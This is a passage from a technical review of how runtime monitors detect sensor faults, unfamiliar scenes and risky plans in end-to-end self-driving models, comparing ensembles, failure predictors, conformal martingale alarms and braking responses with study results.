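Engineers can train a fault detector on simulated damage. Tao and colleagues simulated thirteen faults, including mud on the lens and a blocked wedge of the lidar's view. At high severity, twelve of them raised the affected sensor's unreliability score to at least 3.2 times normal. The other, a colour shift, raised it to only 1.1 times normal, but was also the mildest fault. The researchers state that these tests do not establish that the score detects real-world out-of-distribution inputs in general. A car would also need a novelty score. A high novelty score with a normal fault score would suggest that the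 scene, rather than a faulty sensor, was the cause.

### Evidence from object detection

Most experiments with several sensors measure how well a system detects objects, so they show only indirectly what a monitor could do for an end-to-end driving model.

Lou and colleagues used a small network for each sensor to convert that sensor's uncertainty into features comparable across sensors. Another network then used these features to adjust the confidence of each detection before fusion. The table shows average precision, a standard accuracy measure, for cars that are moderately difficult to detect. The first two rows and the last three come from different datasets.

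| Condition | Ignoring uncertainty | Using uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 81.9% | 81.9% |
| Camera blinded by a bright spot | 78.3% | 81.8% |
| Clear, second dataset | 48.0% | 48.4% |
| Snow | 41.1% | 44.3% |
| Dense fog | 31.9% | 35.5% |

Weighting by uncertainty almost cancelled the effect of blinding the camera, because the lidar was intact. In fog, which affects both sensors, the weighting recovered less than a quarter of the lost performance. The fog test had only 88 scenes, and the reported results cover only cars. Estimating uncertainty also slowed the camera detector from 40 frames per second to 6.

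Kuhn trained a failure predictor for each sensor, a network that learns from labelled errors to recognise data on which a detector will do badly. The AUROC was 0.88 for the camera and 0.66 for the lidar, so even on a common scale, an alarming lidar rank would warrant less weight than an equally alarming camera rank. Using the predictions to weight the sensors raised the average overlap between detected and true boxes from 78.7% to 82.3%. On the 171 lidar scans that the predictor rated hardest, the average rose from 57.1% to 66.8%.

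For objects of moderate difficulty, precision rose from 70.6% to 79.1% for cars but only from 54.4% to 54.6% for pedestrians, and it fell slightly for cyclists. Kuhn suggests that cyclists are hard to detect in sparse lidar data, yet the system often gave the lidar more weight because it did better overall. A single reliability weight for a whole sensor can therefore be wrong for the people a monitor most needs to protect.

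*Multimodal Detection of Unknown Objects on Roads for Autonomous Driving* (Bogdoll, Eisen and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that looks for unknown objects directly. The system groups lidar points on the road into clusters of at least 30 and discards the clusters that a lidar detector recognises. For each remaining cluster, it crops the matching part of the camera image and passes it to the foundation model CLIP. If CLIP gives all 16 familiar categories a probability below 0.25, the system reports an unknown object.

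The monitor correctly flagged a dumpster, but it also flagged parts of trees and mistook a large box for a truck. The researchers could not report a detection rate because no public multi-sensor dataset had labels for unknown objects. Liu and colleagues have since released a simulated dataset with such labels, but it has only 245 samples.

The design also lets CLIP use the camera image to reject lidar detections. In one scene, the lidar detected smoke that was invisible in the image, and CLIP filtered out the detection. This step reduces false alarms, but at night it could suppress a warning about a real obstacle that only the lidar can detect.

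### Tests on end-to-end models

Few tests from 2025 or 2026 cover end-to-end models with several sensors, and they measure driving with damaged or missing sensors, not alarms about unfamiliar pedestrians. The most relevant is the closed-loop study by Tao and colleagues, in CARLA. During training, their software damages the sensor data and records the severity M of the damage in each cell, from 0 to 1. The network learns an unreliability score V that should rise with the damage:

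V(damaged) = V(clean) × exp(αM)

With α = 3, a completely destroyed cell should score about 20 times as high as a clean one. The model then multiplies the cell's features by exp(−ηV), where η is a learned positive number, so damaged cells have less influence on the path. A second set of weights shifts the model's reliance from one whole sensor to another.

The table compares its driving score with those of TransFuser and a model that weights both sensors equally. The score runs from 0 to 100 and combines the distance completed with penalties for collisions and other infractions.

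| Damaged sensor | Equal weights | TransFuser | Tao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 14.7 | 32.1 | 42.6 |
| Lidar | 16.2 | 36.4 | 44.9 |
| Both | 10.8 | 24.5 | 38.2 |

The new model scored highest in every condition, but each result averages three runs that typically varied by five to seven points, so its smaller leads over TransFuser are uncertain. The test faults were of the same kinds as those in training, though on new routes and sometimes more severe. The model outputs waypoints, so its results are only indirect evidence about models that output control commands directly.

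*MAMMOTH* (2026) tests an off-road driving model with an ordinary camera, a thermal camera and a three-dimensional point cloud. The researchers switched off one sensor at a time for 12 minutes of driving, by day and by night. Collisions were more frequent without the point cloud.

There is even less evidence from public roads. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* applied 41 kinds of distortion to camera images and 31 to lidar data, and tested on a full-size car. But its end-to-end model used only the camera, while the lidar fed a separate perception pipeline. Some distortions that looked mild on recordings caused lane departures or collisions on the road, so recordings alone are not enough to decide which sensor faults a monitor can ignore.

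### Shared failures and ignored sensors

Adding a second sensor helps less when it fails in the same places as the first. In Cao and colleagues' data, the camera detector missed 57.9% of pedestrians and the lidar detector missed 50.8%. If the misses were independent, the two detectors would miss the same pedestrian 29.4% of the time, but they did so 37.1% of the time. Distance probably explains part of the excess, since faraway people are hard for either sensor to detect. Kuhn similarly found that the lidar-only detector's average overlap fell from 73.3% to 57.8% on images that the camera's failure predictor rated as difficult.

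An agreement check cannot detect a pedestrian whom both sensors miss, because both report an empty road. Fog, snow and a parked van can all cause this. A monitor could instead measure how far each sensor can currently detect known objects, such as kerbs and lamp posts, and treat a sharp fall in both ranges as a warning. Adding radar may also help in fog.

The opposite problem arises when the sensors work but the driving model has learned to ignore one of them. Training may reward this if the camera alone predicts the expert's driving well enough. Tao and colleagues guard against it by giving each sensor at least 15% of the trust and penalising uneven trust when both sensors are clean. Another remedy is to remove sensors at random during training. *MambaFusion* (2026) did this with an object detector, which kept 87.9% of its overall score without the camera and 79.7% without the lidar.

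Auditors can test whether a model ignores a sensor by replacing that sensor's data with data from another scene and measuring how much the path or brake command changes. They could also adapt Yang and colleagues' pedestrian-removal test by deleting a pedestrian's lidar points while leaving the image unchanged. If the output barely changes, the fused representation may contain little lidar information, and a fused score may therefore be useless for detecting what only the lidar shows. An agreement check that processes the lidar data separately is then more valuable because it could flag a pedestrian that the driving model is unlikely to respond to.

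## Predicting whether the planned path is bad

A novelty score measures how unusual the sensor input is. A monitor can instead estimate the chance that the driving model's current plan will end badly. Such a monitor could avoid raising an alarm when a scene is strange but harmless, and could flag a bad plan on an ordinary street, where a novelty score would be low.

Some of these monitors measure how much several networks disagree about what the car should do. Others are failure predictors trained on labelled examples of good and bad plans.

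Forecasting failures can expose more of them in testing than looking for novel inputs. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) compares ways of choosing which moments of simulated drives to test further. Choosing by forecast risk rather than with the autoencoder monitor SelfOracle gave a failure rate 21% higher for TransFuser and 44% higher for InterFuser, another end-to-end model. But the method was used to find faults before deployment, so the result does not show how well the forecasts would work as an alarm in a moving car.

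### Disagreement between networks

A deep ensemble is a set of networks that usually share a design and training data but start from different random weights. Training pushes them towards the same answer on familiar roads. It puts no such pressure on their answers to unfamiliar inputs, so those answers tend to spread out. If network t outputs yₜ, and the average of all T outputs is ȳ, the monitor can use the variance as its score:

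s = (1/T) Σₜ (yₜ − ȳ)²

Monte Carlo dropout gets several predictions from a single network. Dropout switches off random units in the network at each training step so that the network relies less on any one of them. Engineers normally disable it after training, but for Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on, run the same image through the network T times, and calculate the variance of the outputs. This takes less memory than an ensemble but still requires T runs.

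Suppose five networks receive an image of a person lying in the lane and output brake commands of 0, 0, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, where 1 is full braking. The variance is 0.16, which is high. If all five output 0, the variance is 0, just as it would be on an empty road. An ensemble can therefore flag the person only if its networks' outputs differ, and networks trained on the same recordings may all fail to brake.

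Researchers tried these methods on direct-control models early on. *Spatial Uncertainty Sampling for End-to-End Control* (2018) applied dropout to a network that outputs steering commands, and used the spread of those outputs to share control with a human. *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (2018) extracted uncertainty measures in real time from camera-to-steering networks in a simulator. *Ensemble Bayesian Decision Making with Redundant Deep Perceptual Control Policies* (2018) proposed an ensemble of driving networks, each of which outputs a distribution of commands, to cope with failed sensors.

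*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) reports a later and larger test in the same simulator as SelfOracle. The driving model was DAVE-2, a small network that steers from camera images. The car left the track 265 times in the test drives. Some of these failures happened in darkness, rain, snow or fog, and others happened in familiar sunshine because researchers had deliberately built faults into the network. The table averages the results for warnings one, two and three seconds ahead.

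| Monitor | Recall | Precision | Recall, faulty networks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five networks | 94% | 78% | 92% |
| Dropout, 32 runs | 92% | 37% | 95% |
| SelfOracle (autoencoder) | 79% | 60% | 57% |
| ThirdEye (attention maps) | 88% | 24% | 95% |

The last column shows the main advantage over novelty detection. The autoencoder missed 43% of the failures in sunshine, while the ensemble missed only 8%. The ensemble also took only 2.5 milliseconds per image, though DAVE-2 is tiny by current standards.

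These figures are probably optimistic. Grewal and colleagues report each monitor at the threshold that worked best on the test drives, and failures were far more common in those drives than on real roads, which raises precision. The ensemble's recall was 100% one second before a failure but only 84% three seconds before.

The result for faulty networks also needs careful interpretation, because the ensemble did not measure the faulty network's own uncertainty. The drives came from earlier studies, and the ensemble consisted of newly trained, working networks. It may have reacted to the odd positions the faulty network had steered the car into. Detecting such positions is useful for keeping a car on a track, but it may not warn of a collision with a pedestrian, since the car may be centred in its lane just before it hits them.

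### RiskMonitor

Disagreement about where to drive is a weak indicator of whether the chosen path will hit someone. In *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) estimate that risk directly with a failure predictor called RiskMonitor. The results below come from the paper's 2026 revision.

They started with a trained planner and froze it so that their work could not change its driving. They ran it on the 700 training scenes of nuScenes and stored its planned paths. They also stored parts of its internal representation, namely a list of numbers that encodes the plan and a separate list for each nearby road user. In UniAD, each list has 256 numbers.

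Next, they used the recordings to label every plan. They counted a plan as a collision if, at any half-second step over the next three seconds, it would bring the car within a metre of where another road user actually went. This includes near misses, so "conflict" is a better word. About 8% of UniAD's plans met this definition.

They then trained a small network to predict the label. It combines the lists by cross-attention, in which the plan determines how much weight each road user receives. If q is a learned transformation of the plan's list, and kₐ and vₐ are learned transformations of the list for road user a, then:

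- wₐ = exp(q·kₐ / √d) / Σᵦ exp(q·kᵦ / √d)
- z = Σₐ wₐvₐ

Here d is the length of q, and the weights wₐ add up to 1. A cyclist whose list matches the plan's in the relevant way can account for most of z, while a car parked far behind adds almost nothing. A final layer turns z into a probability of conflict. Because conflicts are rare, Xiong and colleagues trained four copies of the model, each on all the conflicts and a quarter of the harmless plans, and averaged their predictions.

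This version, RiskMonitor-T, has to infer distances from encoded lists. But planners such as UniAD also output each road user's position and several predicted paths. A second version, RiskMonitor-G, adds the gap between the car and each road user at six future moments, for every predicted path, plus the road user's size, heading and type. It also calculates a separate risk rₐ for each road user and adds the highest one:

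P(conflict) = σ(f(z) + maxₐ rₐ)

The function f is a small learned network, and σ converts any number into a probability. The formula uses the maximum because a single conflict is enough to make the plan bad.

The table gives results for UniAD on 150 scenes that the monitors had not seen. Average precision is precision averaged over all levels of recall, and guessing would give about 8%.

| Monitor | AUROC | Average precision |
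|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, spread of the path's endpoint | 0.599 | 11% |
| Dropout, spread of the path's endpoint | 0.640 | 12% |
| Hand-written overlap rule | 0.786 | 37% |
| Ensemble, vote of the overlap rule | 0.815 | 43% |
| RiskMonitor-T | 0.824 | 36% |
| RiskMonitor-G | 0.903 | 62% |

The overlap rule checks whether the planned path comes within a metre of any road user's most likely predicted path. Xiong and colleagues present 0.815 as the result for a deep ensemble, but its members vote on the overlap rule; plain disagreement among members scored only 0.599.

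This looks very different from the success of ensembles in the DAVE-2 test, partly because the failures are of a different kind. When steering networks disagree about a bend, the car may well leave the road, but five planners can disagree harmlessly about how fast to drive along an empty street, or agree on a path through a pedestrian. The ensembles were also built differently. Xiong and colleagues retrained only UniAD's later stages, so all five members shared a detector and tracker and could not disagree about a pedestrian the tracker had missed.

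Even the better version of RiskMonitor raises many false alarms. Xiong and colleagues merged consecutive alarms into one event and counted it as a false alarm if no conflict occurred during it or in the next three seconds. They then set the thresholds so that every monitor had the same false alarm rate on UniAD.

| One false alarm every | Conflicts detected, RiskMonitor-G | RiskMonitor-T | Overlap rule |
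|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 53% | 41% | 39% |
| 1 minute | 69% | 56% | 68% |
| 30 seconds | 84% | 68% | 75% |

A car that braked for each of these false alarms would brake needlessly 30 times an hour and still miss about half of the conflicts. The recordings total only 50 minutes, which is too short to measure how many conflicts the monitor would catch at one false alarm an hour. The planners' own plans entered a new conflict every 26 to 45 seconds, which suggests that the label is too broad for a braking system. Counting only impacts, or only close passes at speed, might reduce the number of alarms.

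RiskMonitor also depends on what the planner has detected. In about 11% of UniAD's conflicts, the planner had missed the object. At a threshold that flagged 10% of harmless plans, RiskMonitor-G caught 79% of conflicts with detected objects but only 17.5% of those with missed ones. With VAD, the two rates were similar, at 70% and 75%. A likely reason is that UniAD's later stages receive only the objects it tracks, whereas the VAD version of the monitor received the 100 detections with the highest confidence, even when that confidence was low.

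The monitor may have particular trouble with a person on an otherwise empty road. The UniAD results leave out 1,369 of the 6,019 test frames because the planner was tracking no vehicle in them, so the monitor could not produce a score. A scene with a person lying in the lane at night could easily have no tracked vehicle either.

### Braking when RiskMonitor raises an alarm

Xiong and colleagues also tested whether the alarms came early enough to be useful. They connected the monitors to UniAD in NeuroNCAP, a simulator that re-creates nuScenes scenes and adds a road user on a collision course. At the first alarm, the car braked at up to 6 metres per second squared and kept braking until the run ended. The table shows the percentage of runs that ended in a collision, with 50 runs in each of 20 situations.

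| Scenario | UniAD alone | With RiskMonitor-G | With RiskMonitor-T | With the overlap rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary object ahead | 36.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% | 1.4% |
| Oncoming road user | 85.2% | 55.6% | 43.6% | 81.6% |
| Road user from the side | 70.0% | 14.8% | 30.0% | 16.8% |
| Average | 63.9% | 23.7% | 26.5% | 33.3% |

Here "collision" means an actual impact, so this is stronger evidence than the open-loop results. But much of the benefit did not require a learned monitor, since the overlap rule did nearly as well as RiskMonitor-G except with oncoming road users.

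Every scenario in the test was dangerous, so unnecessary braking did not lower the score. A program that braked at the start of every run might also have scored well, but Xiong and colleagues do not report that comparison. They describe the braking policy as a proof of concept and do not claim it is ready for real roads. They also do not give separate results for pedestrians.

On routes where the car also has to make progress, a poor uncertainty signal can make driving worse overall. *AutoAgent0* (2026) tests SparseDriveV2, a planner that scores several candidate paths. A monitor signaled the car to slow down when the scores were too close to show a clear best path. The success rate over 160 simulated routes fell from 63.8% to 46.3%.

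### An audit of monitors on VAD

RiskMonitor-G improved on RiskMonitor-T by using outputs that the planner already produces, so a monitor may not need the internal representation at all. Advani and colleagues tested this on VAD. They first counted a plan as bad if it was more than two metres from the human driver's path on average, or if it hit a road user whom the human's path avoided. By this definition, 31% of the plans were bad.

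| Information available to the monitor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Novelty of the camera features | 0.500 |
| Novelty of the bird's-eye-view features | 0.526 |
| Car's speed and motion, navigation command | 0.753 |
| Planned path, navigation command | 0.815 |
| Planner's internal planning representation | 0.844 |
| Speed and motion, command and planned path | 0.900 |
| All of the last two rows | 0.890 |

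The novelty scores were useless for predicting whether the planned path was bad. A failure predictor trained on the planning representation did well, but one that received only the car's motion, the navigation command and the planned path did better. Adding the planning representation to those inputs gave no clear improvement, so these results give no clear reason to use the model's internal representations for this task.

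The 0.900 is less impressive than it looks, because the label mostly measures distance from the human's path, and that distance grows with speed. If the planner drives 10% faster than the human, the two paths are 2.6 metres apart at 15 metres per second but only 0.9 metres apart at 5, averaged over six points in the next three seconds. The first plan counts as bad and the second as good, although the relative error is the same. A monitor can therefore score well partly by recognising fast driving.

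Turning has a similar effect. When Advani and colleagues defined a bad plan as one whose final heading was more than 10 degrees off, the navigation command alone predicted bad plans with an AUROC of 0.795, because such errors are much more common in turns. Among sharply curved paths, every monitor performed close to chance.

The most relevant label for pedestrians is whether the plan would pass within a metre of another road user. On this label, a monitor with the car's motion, command and path scored 0.703. The planning representation scored 0.705, and a version that also used the lists for 32 road users scored 0.697. These results are modest. The first monitor had no information about where other road users were, so it could learn only that some speeds and manoeuvres tend to bring the car close to them. The planning representation added almost nothing, which fits Yang and colleagues' finding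 that planners barely respond when a pedestrian disappears.

### How the two studies fit together

On VAD, Xiong and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.851 for RiskMonitor-T and 0.907 for RiskMonitor-G, with a label that also uses a one-metre margin. The gap between 0.907 and 0.70 may exist because RiskMonitor-G receives the predicted path of every detected road user, which is needed to judge whether the planned path will cross another. None of the monitors in the audit received those predicted paths.

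RiskMonitor-T is harder to reconcile with the audit because it also relies on VAD's internal lists. The labels differed slightly, since 12.8% of plans counted as too close in the audit and 7.7% did in Xiong and colleagues' work. RiskMonitor-T also used 100 road users instead of 32 and averaged four networks. Nobody has tested which of these differences matters.

Xiong and colleagues show that a monitor using internal lists and predicted paths together beats one using the lists alone, and usually beats a hand-written rule applied to the predicted paths. They did not train a monitor on the predicted paths alone, an important comparison missing from the studies. If such a monitor matched RiskMonitor-G, developers could do without the internal lists, which are awkward to extract and change whenever the planner is retrained. The audit gives some reason to expect that result. Until someone tests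 this, a developer would do well to start with the outputs and add internal data only if it clearly helps.

### Failures missing from the training data

A failure predictor learns from the failures in its training data, and an unfamiliar pedestrian may cause a kind that isn't there. Xiong and colleagues tested RiskMonitor on new scenes but not on new kinds of conflict. In the simulator, for example, the training and test runs both included stationary, oncoming and crossing road users. They also found that the planner's internal lists cluster by recording, with little overlap between training and test scenes in NeuroNCAP. A monitor based on those lists may partly learn which recordings contained conflicts.

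Predicted paths should transfer better to new situations. If the planner detects a man carrying a mattress and predicts that he will cross the car's path, the plan is dangerous whatever he looks like. But the prediction may be wrong because he is unusual. In the Tempe crash, a monitor that compared the woman's predicted path with the car's would have found little or no overlap until about 1.5 seconds before impact.

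A novelty score is worth keeping alongside a failure predictor because it can indicate when a scene is unlike the predictor's training data, even if it can't rank everyday errors. Novelty scored 0.500 in the audit, but this is weak evidence against keeping it. The test scenes came from the same collection as VAD's training data, so they probably included few truly unfamiliar situations.

*REDOUBT* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a monitor that checks both whether the scene is familiar and whether the plan has a low estimated risk. The monitor triggers an alarm if either check fails, so an unfamiliar scene triggers one even when the planner is confident.

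To measure familiarity, they use flow matching, a continuous relative of the normalising flow. They train a network u to move points gradually from a simple distribution, a mixture of bell curves, to the distribution of the planner's internal representations. To score a new scene, they start from its representation z₁ and follow the movement backwards to a point z₀ in the simple distribution. The log-likelihood of the scene is:

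log p(z₁) = log p₀(z₀) − ∫₀¹ ∇·u(zₜ) dt

The integral corrects for how much the movement spreads points out or squeezes them together. A low result means the scene is unlike the training data.

A separate network estimates the chance that the plan will cause a collision or leave the drivable area. Violations are rare in recordings, so Wang and colleagues generate labels from distances. They cover the car with circles of radius R and measure the distance d from each circle's centre to the nearest obstacle. Each circle adds a penalty of exp(R − d) − 1 when d is less than R, and zero otherwise. A plan counts as a violation if its average penalty over time exceeds a threshold. The monitor also adjusts both scores based on the planner's confidence in its candidate paths.

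The method was tested on four planners with nuPlan, a large collection of recorded drives that comes with a simulator. The planners were trained only on the more common half of nuPlan's 73 types of situation, and the other half was treated as unfamiliar. The table gives averages for closed-loop tests in which other road users reacted to the car.

| Task | Simpler score from the planner's confidence, AUROC | REDOUBT, AUROC |
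|---|---|---|
| Recognise an unfamiliar type of situation | 0.653 | 0.821 |
| Predict an at-fault collision | 0.657 | 0.757 |
| Predict leaving the drivable area | 0.671 | 0.795 |

These are clear improvements, but the scores are too weak to act on alone. If the monitor were set to catch 95% of collisions, it would also flag 58% of the runs without a collision. The computation adds only 3 to 11 milliseconds per plan.

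The paper also reports that the combined monitor detected 90.5% of unsafe cases, compared with 65.7% for a simpler familiarity score alone. Every unfamiliar situation counts as unsafe in this figure, even if the car drove without a violation. The paper gives no false-alarm rate for the figure, and a monitor that always raised an alarm would score 100%. When REDOUBT's familiarity score flags only 5% of familiar scenes, it misses 61% of unfamiliar ones, so detecting 90.5% probably required many more false alarms.

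For unfamiliar pedestrians, the bigger limitation is that REDOUBT assumes the objects are already known. Its planners receive a map and a list of road users with their positions, not camera images. The man with the mattress would be listed as an ordinary pedestrian, and a person the detector missed would not be listed at all. In REDOUBT, "unfamiliar" means an uncommon traffic situation, such as driving through a drop-off area. Combining a familiarity score with a risk estimate could still work with sensor data if developers took the score from a vision foundation model, as Keser and colleagues did, and the risk estimate from something like RiskMonitor-G.

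### What survives for a direct-control model

A direct-control model lacks the planned and predicted paths that helped RiskMonitor-G most. Of the methods above, disagreement between networks is the easiest to transfer to such a model. Developers could train several complete networks, including the parts that process the images, and compare their brake commands as well as their steering. The DAVE-2 results support using disagreement to predict when the car will leave the road, but no experiment described here shows that it works for pedestrians.

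A failure predictor is harder to build because labelling its training data requires knowing the path the car would take. Engineers could estimate that path by assuming that the car holds its current command for three seconds, but this misjudges a model that is about to brake. At 30 km/h, a car that does not brake travels 25 metres in three seconds, so a pedestrian 20 metres ahead would count as a collision. If the model braked at 6 metres per second squared after one second, the car would stop after about 14 metres, before reaching the pedestrian.

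A better label comes from letting the model drive in a simulator and recording whether it hits someone within the next three seconds. The predictor could then learn from the model's internal representation, the car's speed and the current commands. The audit's results suggest that its accuracy may be low. Without the positions of other road users, monitors on VAD reached only about 0.70 for close passes, even though they had three seconds of planned path, which contains more information than a single brake command.

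Developers could restore the missing information by running a separate pedestrian detector and predictor beside the driving model. The monitor would compare the predicted pedestrian paths with the car's likely movement, much as the overlap rule does. This adds part of a perception pipeline, with its usual errors, but the separate detector might catch people that the driving model misses. RiskMonitor lacks this advantage when it relies on UniAD's own tracker.

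Another option is a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will develop if the car takes given actions. It can therefore work from commands, without an explicit path for each pedestrian. *SAFER* (2026) adds a part that estimates the probability of a collision within 1.6 seconds. The paper tests the system on recorded collisions and collision-free drives, using the recorded history and the driver's actual actions, with no planner involved. A monitor for a direct-control model could supply that model's commands instead, but it would have to guess the commands that come next.

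The short horizon is a problem at higher speeds. At 50 km/h, a car travels 22 metres in 1.6 seconds but needs about 30 metres to stop, so braking after an alarm based only on that horizon could reduce the force of an impact but not prevent it. A world model must also have learned how people move. If its training data contain nobody lying in the road, it may predict an empty lane as confidently as the driving model does.

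## Turning scores into an alarm and a response

A monitor that scores every camera frame processes tens of thousands of frames an hour, so even a small error rate produces frequent false alarms. Combining evidence from several frames reduces them, but it also delays the alarm, which may leave the car less time to brake. The acceptable delay depends on the danger and on what the car will do when the alarm goes off.

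### The arithmetic of false alarms

At 10 frames a second, a monitor scores 36,000 frames an hour. If 1% of harmless frames exceed the threshold, it raises 360 false alarms an hour. Many of these would come in bursts, because a road sign that raises the score in one frame usually raises it in the next few. If they all came in one-second bursts, there would be 36 bursts an hour, or one every 100 seconds.

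Suppose a developer will accept one false alarm in 100 hours. The monitor scores 3.6 million frames in that time, so only about 3 in 10 million harmless frames may exceed the threshold. The developer would need roughly 100 hours of normal driving, not used to train the monitor, to expect one score that high. If the developer had 9,999 stored scores and set the threshold just above the highest, about one new harmless frame in 10,000 would still exceed it, or 3.6 an hour.

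### Conformal p-values and martingales

Combining frames starts with the same rank used earlier to put several sensors on a common scale. Statisticians call this rank a conformal p-value, or p, and they call the stored scores from normal driving the calibration set. A low p means few stored scores are as high as the new one.

If the new frame comes from the same source as the calibration frames, the chance that p is 0.01 or lower is at most 1%, whatever formula produced the score.

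A martingale combines a sequence of p-values into one running total, like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets in every frame that p will be small. One way to update the total is to multiply it by εp^(ε−1) after each frame, where ε is a number between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.5, the multiplier is 0.5/√p, which is above 1 whenever p is below 0.25. In normal driving, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the multiplier averages 1 and the gambler expects no profit. A large total is therefore evidence that the driving is not normal.

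The invented sequence below shows a car approaching a person in an unusual costume.

| Frame | p-value | Multiplier | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 5 | 6.5 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 5 | 33 |
| 6 | 0.04 | 2.5 | 81 |

No single frame is very unusual, since a p-value of 0.01 turns up 360 times in an hour of normal driving, but four low values in a row are much stronger evidence. If the game is fair, the total has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. One more frame with p = 0.04 would raise it to about 200.

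The result depends on ε, so *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020) averages the totals over every ε from 0 to 1. For these six frames, the average is 45. The paper's formula for p omits the 1 that the rank formula adds to the top and bottom of the fraction, so a single frame that scores above the whole calibration set has p = 0 and makes the total infinite, which adding the 1 avoids.

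A martingale that runs for a whole drive can also become too small to respond quickly. The multiplier averages 1 but is usually lower, and with ε = 0.5 the martingale typically shrinks by 18% per frame. After an hour of normal driving, it would be so close to zero that raising it to 100 would take over seven minutes of frames with p = 0.01.

Cai and Koutsoukos use two remedies. One is to calculate the total from only the last N frames, often ten. The other is a cumulative sum, S, which cannot fall below zero:

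Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + log Mₜ − δ)

Here Mₜ is the martingale for the current frame, and δ is an allowance that keeps S near zero in normal driving. In one reported setting, δ is 6 and the alarm goes off when S passes 156. If log M jumped to 20 and stayed there, S would rise by 14 per frame and trigger the alarm after 12 frames.

Restarting the total gives it more chances to rise by luck, so the threshold must be much higher than 100. For one false alarm in 100 hours, a ten-frame window would need a threshold of 3.6 million. Ten p-values of 0.01 are enough to pass it, because each multiplies the total by 5, and 5^10 is about 9.8 million. In theory, a few hundred calibration frames can therefore support an alarm that would otherwise need 100 hours of calibration frames.

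### Why video breaks the guarantee

The mathematics assumes that the frames are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change the probability of the sequence. Successive video frames violate this assumption because each one looks much like the last. If a harmless billboard produces p = 0.01 in one frame, it will probably produce about the same value in the next nine. The total then passes 9 million, even though the ten frames amount to only one piece of evidence. If all ten frames in each window were exact copies, the total would pass 9 million in 1% of windows, or about 36 times an hour.

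Cai and Koutsoukos tried to get around this by using their variational autoencoder to reconstruct the same frame several times, with random variations, and calculating a p-value for each version. Their 2020 paper treats these p-values as independent, but their 2022 paper corrects this because every version depends on the same input. For deep SVDD, which cannot generate variations, they use a window of successive frames and choose its length by measuring how strongly the scores are correlated over time. They acknowledge that the p-values in the window may still not be independent.

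Splitting frames at random between training and calibration can make this problem worse. In the test with an end-to-end model, Cai and Koutsoukos shuffled 633 images and assigned 506 to training and 127 to calibration. A calibration image may come from the same drive as a training image and look almost identical to it, which would make its score too low. Frames from a new drive would then seem more unusual than they are. Keeping each drive's frames together when splitting the data avoids this.

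A developer can still use a martingale as a score, but should set its threshold by counting alarms on complete drives that were not used for training or calibration. If there are no alarms in 300 hours of such driving, the developer can be 95% confident that the true alarm rate is below one per 100 hours.

### Misleading road markings in CARLA

Cai and Koutsoukos used misleading road markings to test a direct-control model that had learned from 14 hours of human driving and received ten images a second. All 105 drives set off an alarm, and 69 ended in a crash.

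In the other 36 drives, the alarm correctly flagged unfamiliar input, but there was no crash to prevent. Cai and Koutsoukos leave open how to distinguish the two groups using only the images. Their figures for detection delay and false alarms come from two other tests.

| Test | False alarms | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-control model, misleading markings | Not reported | Not reported |
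| Emergency braking in simulated rain, 20 frames a second | 0 to 2 in 108 normal drives | 12 to 21 frames (0.6 to 1.0 seconds) |
| Estimating a car's change of heading from real recordings, 7 frames a second | 0 in 50 normal clips | 10 to 16 frames (1.4 to 2.3 seconds) |

The ranges come from different settings and scoring methods. The rain test didn't use saliency maps, while the other test was run both with and without them. The false-alarm counts are low but cover very little driving. The 108 braking runs lasted about seven seconds each, less than 13 minutes in total. Even with no false alarms in that time, the true rate could be as high as 14 an hour. The researchers also tuned the thresholds on the same runs they used for the results.

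Delays of 1.4 to 2.3 seconds would be acceptable for an alarm about rain, but a car at 50 km/h travels 20 to 32 metres in that time, which is too far if the alarm is about a person in the road.

### Slowing down and stopping

| Response | Delay after the alarm | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Fraction of a second | Obstructing traffic if it happens often |
| Brake to a stop | Fraction of a second | A collision from behind |
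| Switch to a simpler planner | Often a frame or less | The new planner may miss the same person |
| Ask the driver | 2.7 seconds on average | A late or clumsy reaction |
| Ask a remote operator | 0.3 to 0.5 seconds for the network, plus thinking time | No operator is free, or the advice is wrong |

Slowing down gives the model more time, makes any impact less severe, and is easy to reverse. But a car that slows whenever the model is uncertain makes poor progress, as happened with the uncertainty signal in *AutoAgent0*.

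Unnecessary hard braking can injure people. NHTSA, the US regulator, examined 258 automated vehicles made by Zoox and concluded that they had contributed to four collisions (*Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles*, 2025). Each involved a vulnerable road user, such as a cyclist or motorcyclist, and three caused injuries. Zoox stated in its recall that the software "may have reacted over-cautiously and braked unnecessarily hard". According to NHTSA's recall notice (2025), this could happen when a cyclist entered a nearby crosswalk or when a motorcyclist approached quickly from behind, in which case the braking endangered the motorcyclist who had triggered it.

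Ordinary emergency-braking systems have caused similar complaints. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* lists 475 reports of needless braking among about 295,000 Hondas, with three crashes and eight injuries. Carrier Management (2024) describes a larger inquiry into about 3 million Hondas, with 2,876 complaints and reports of 47 crashes that may be related. These counts don't give a rate per hour of driving, but they show that a false alarm can cause the kind of harm the monitor is supposed to prevent.

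Staying stopped also has risks. *Guarded Latent TransFuser with a Risk-Aware Decision Layer* (Shu, Hong and Guo, 2026) added simple safeguards to a camera-only version of TransFuser. They held a standing car until the vehicle ahead moved away, stopped a moving car behind obstacles, and kept the path on the predicted road. In 3,625 simulated scenes, the number with a collision or road departure fell from 103 to 90, but the average score also fell, from 0.936 to 0.924, because the held car made less progress. On a separate set of 1,000 scenes, the same safeguards raised the average from 0.921 to 0.971, so the effect of caution on the score depends heavily on the scenes.

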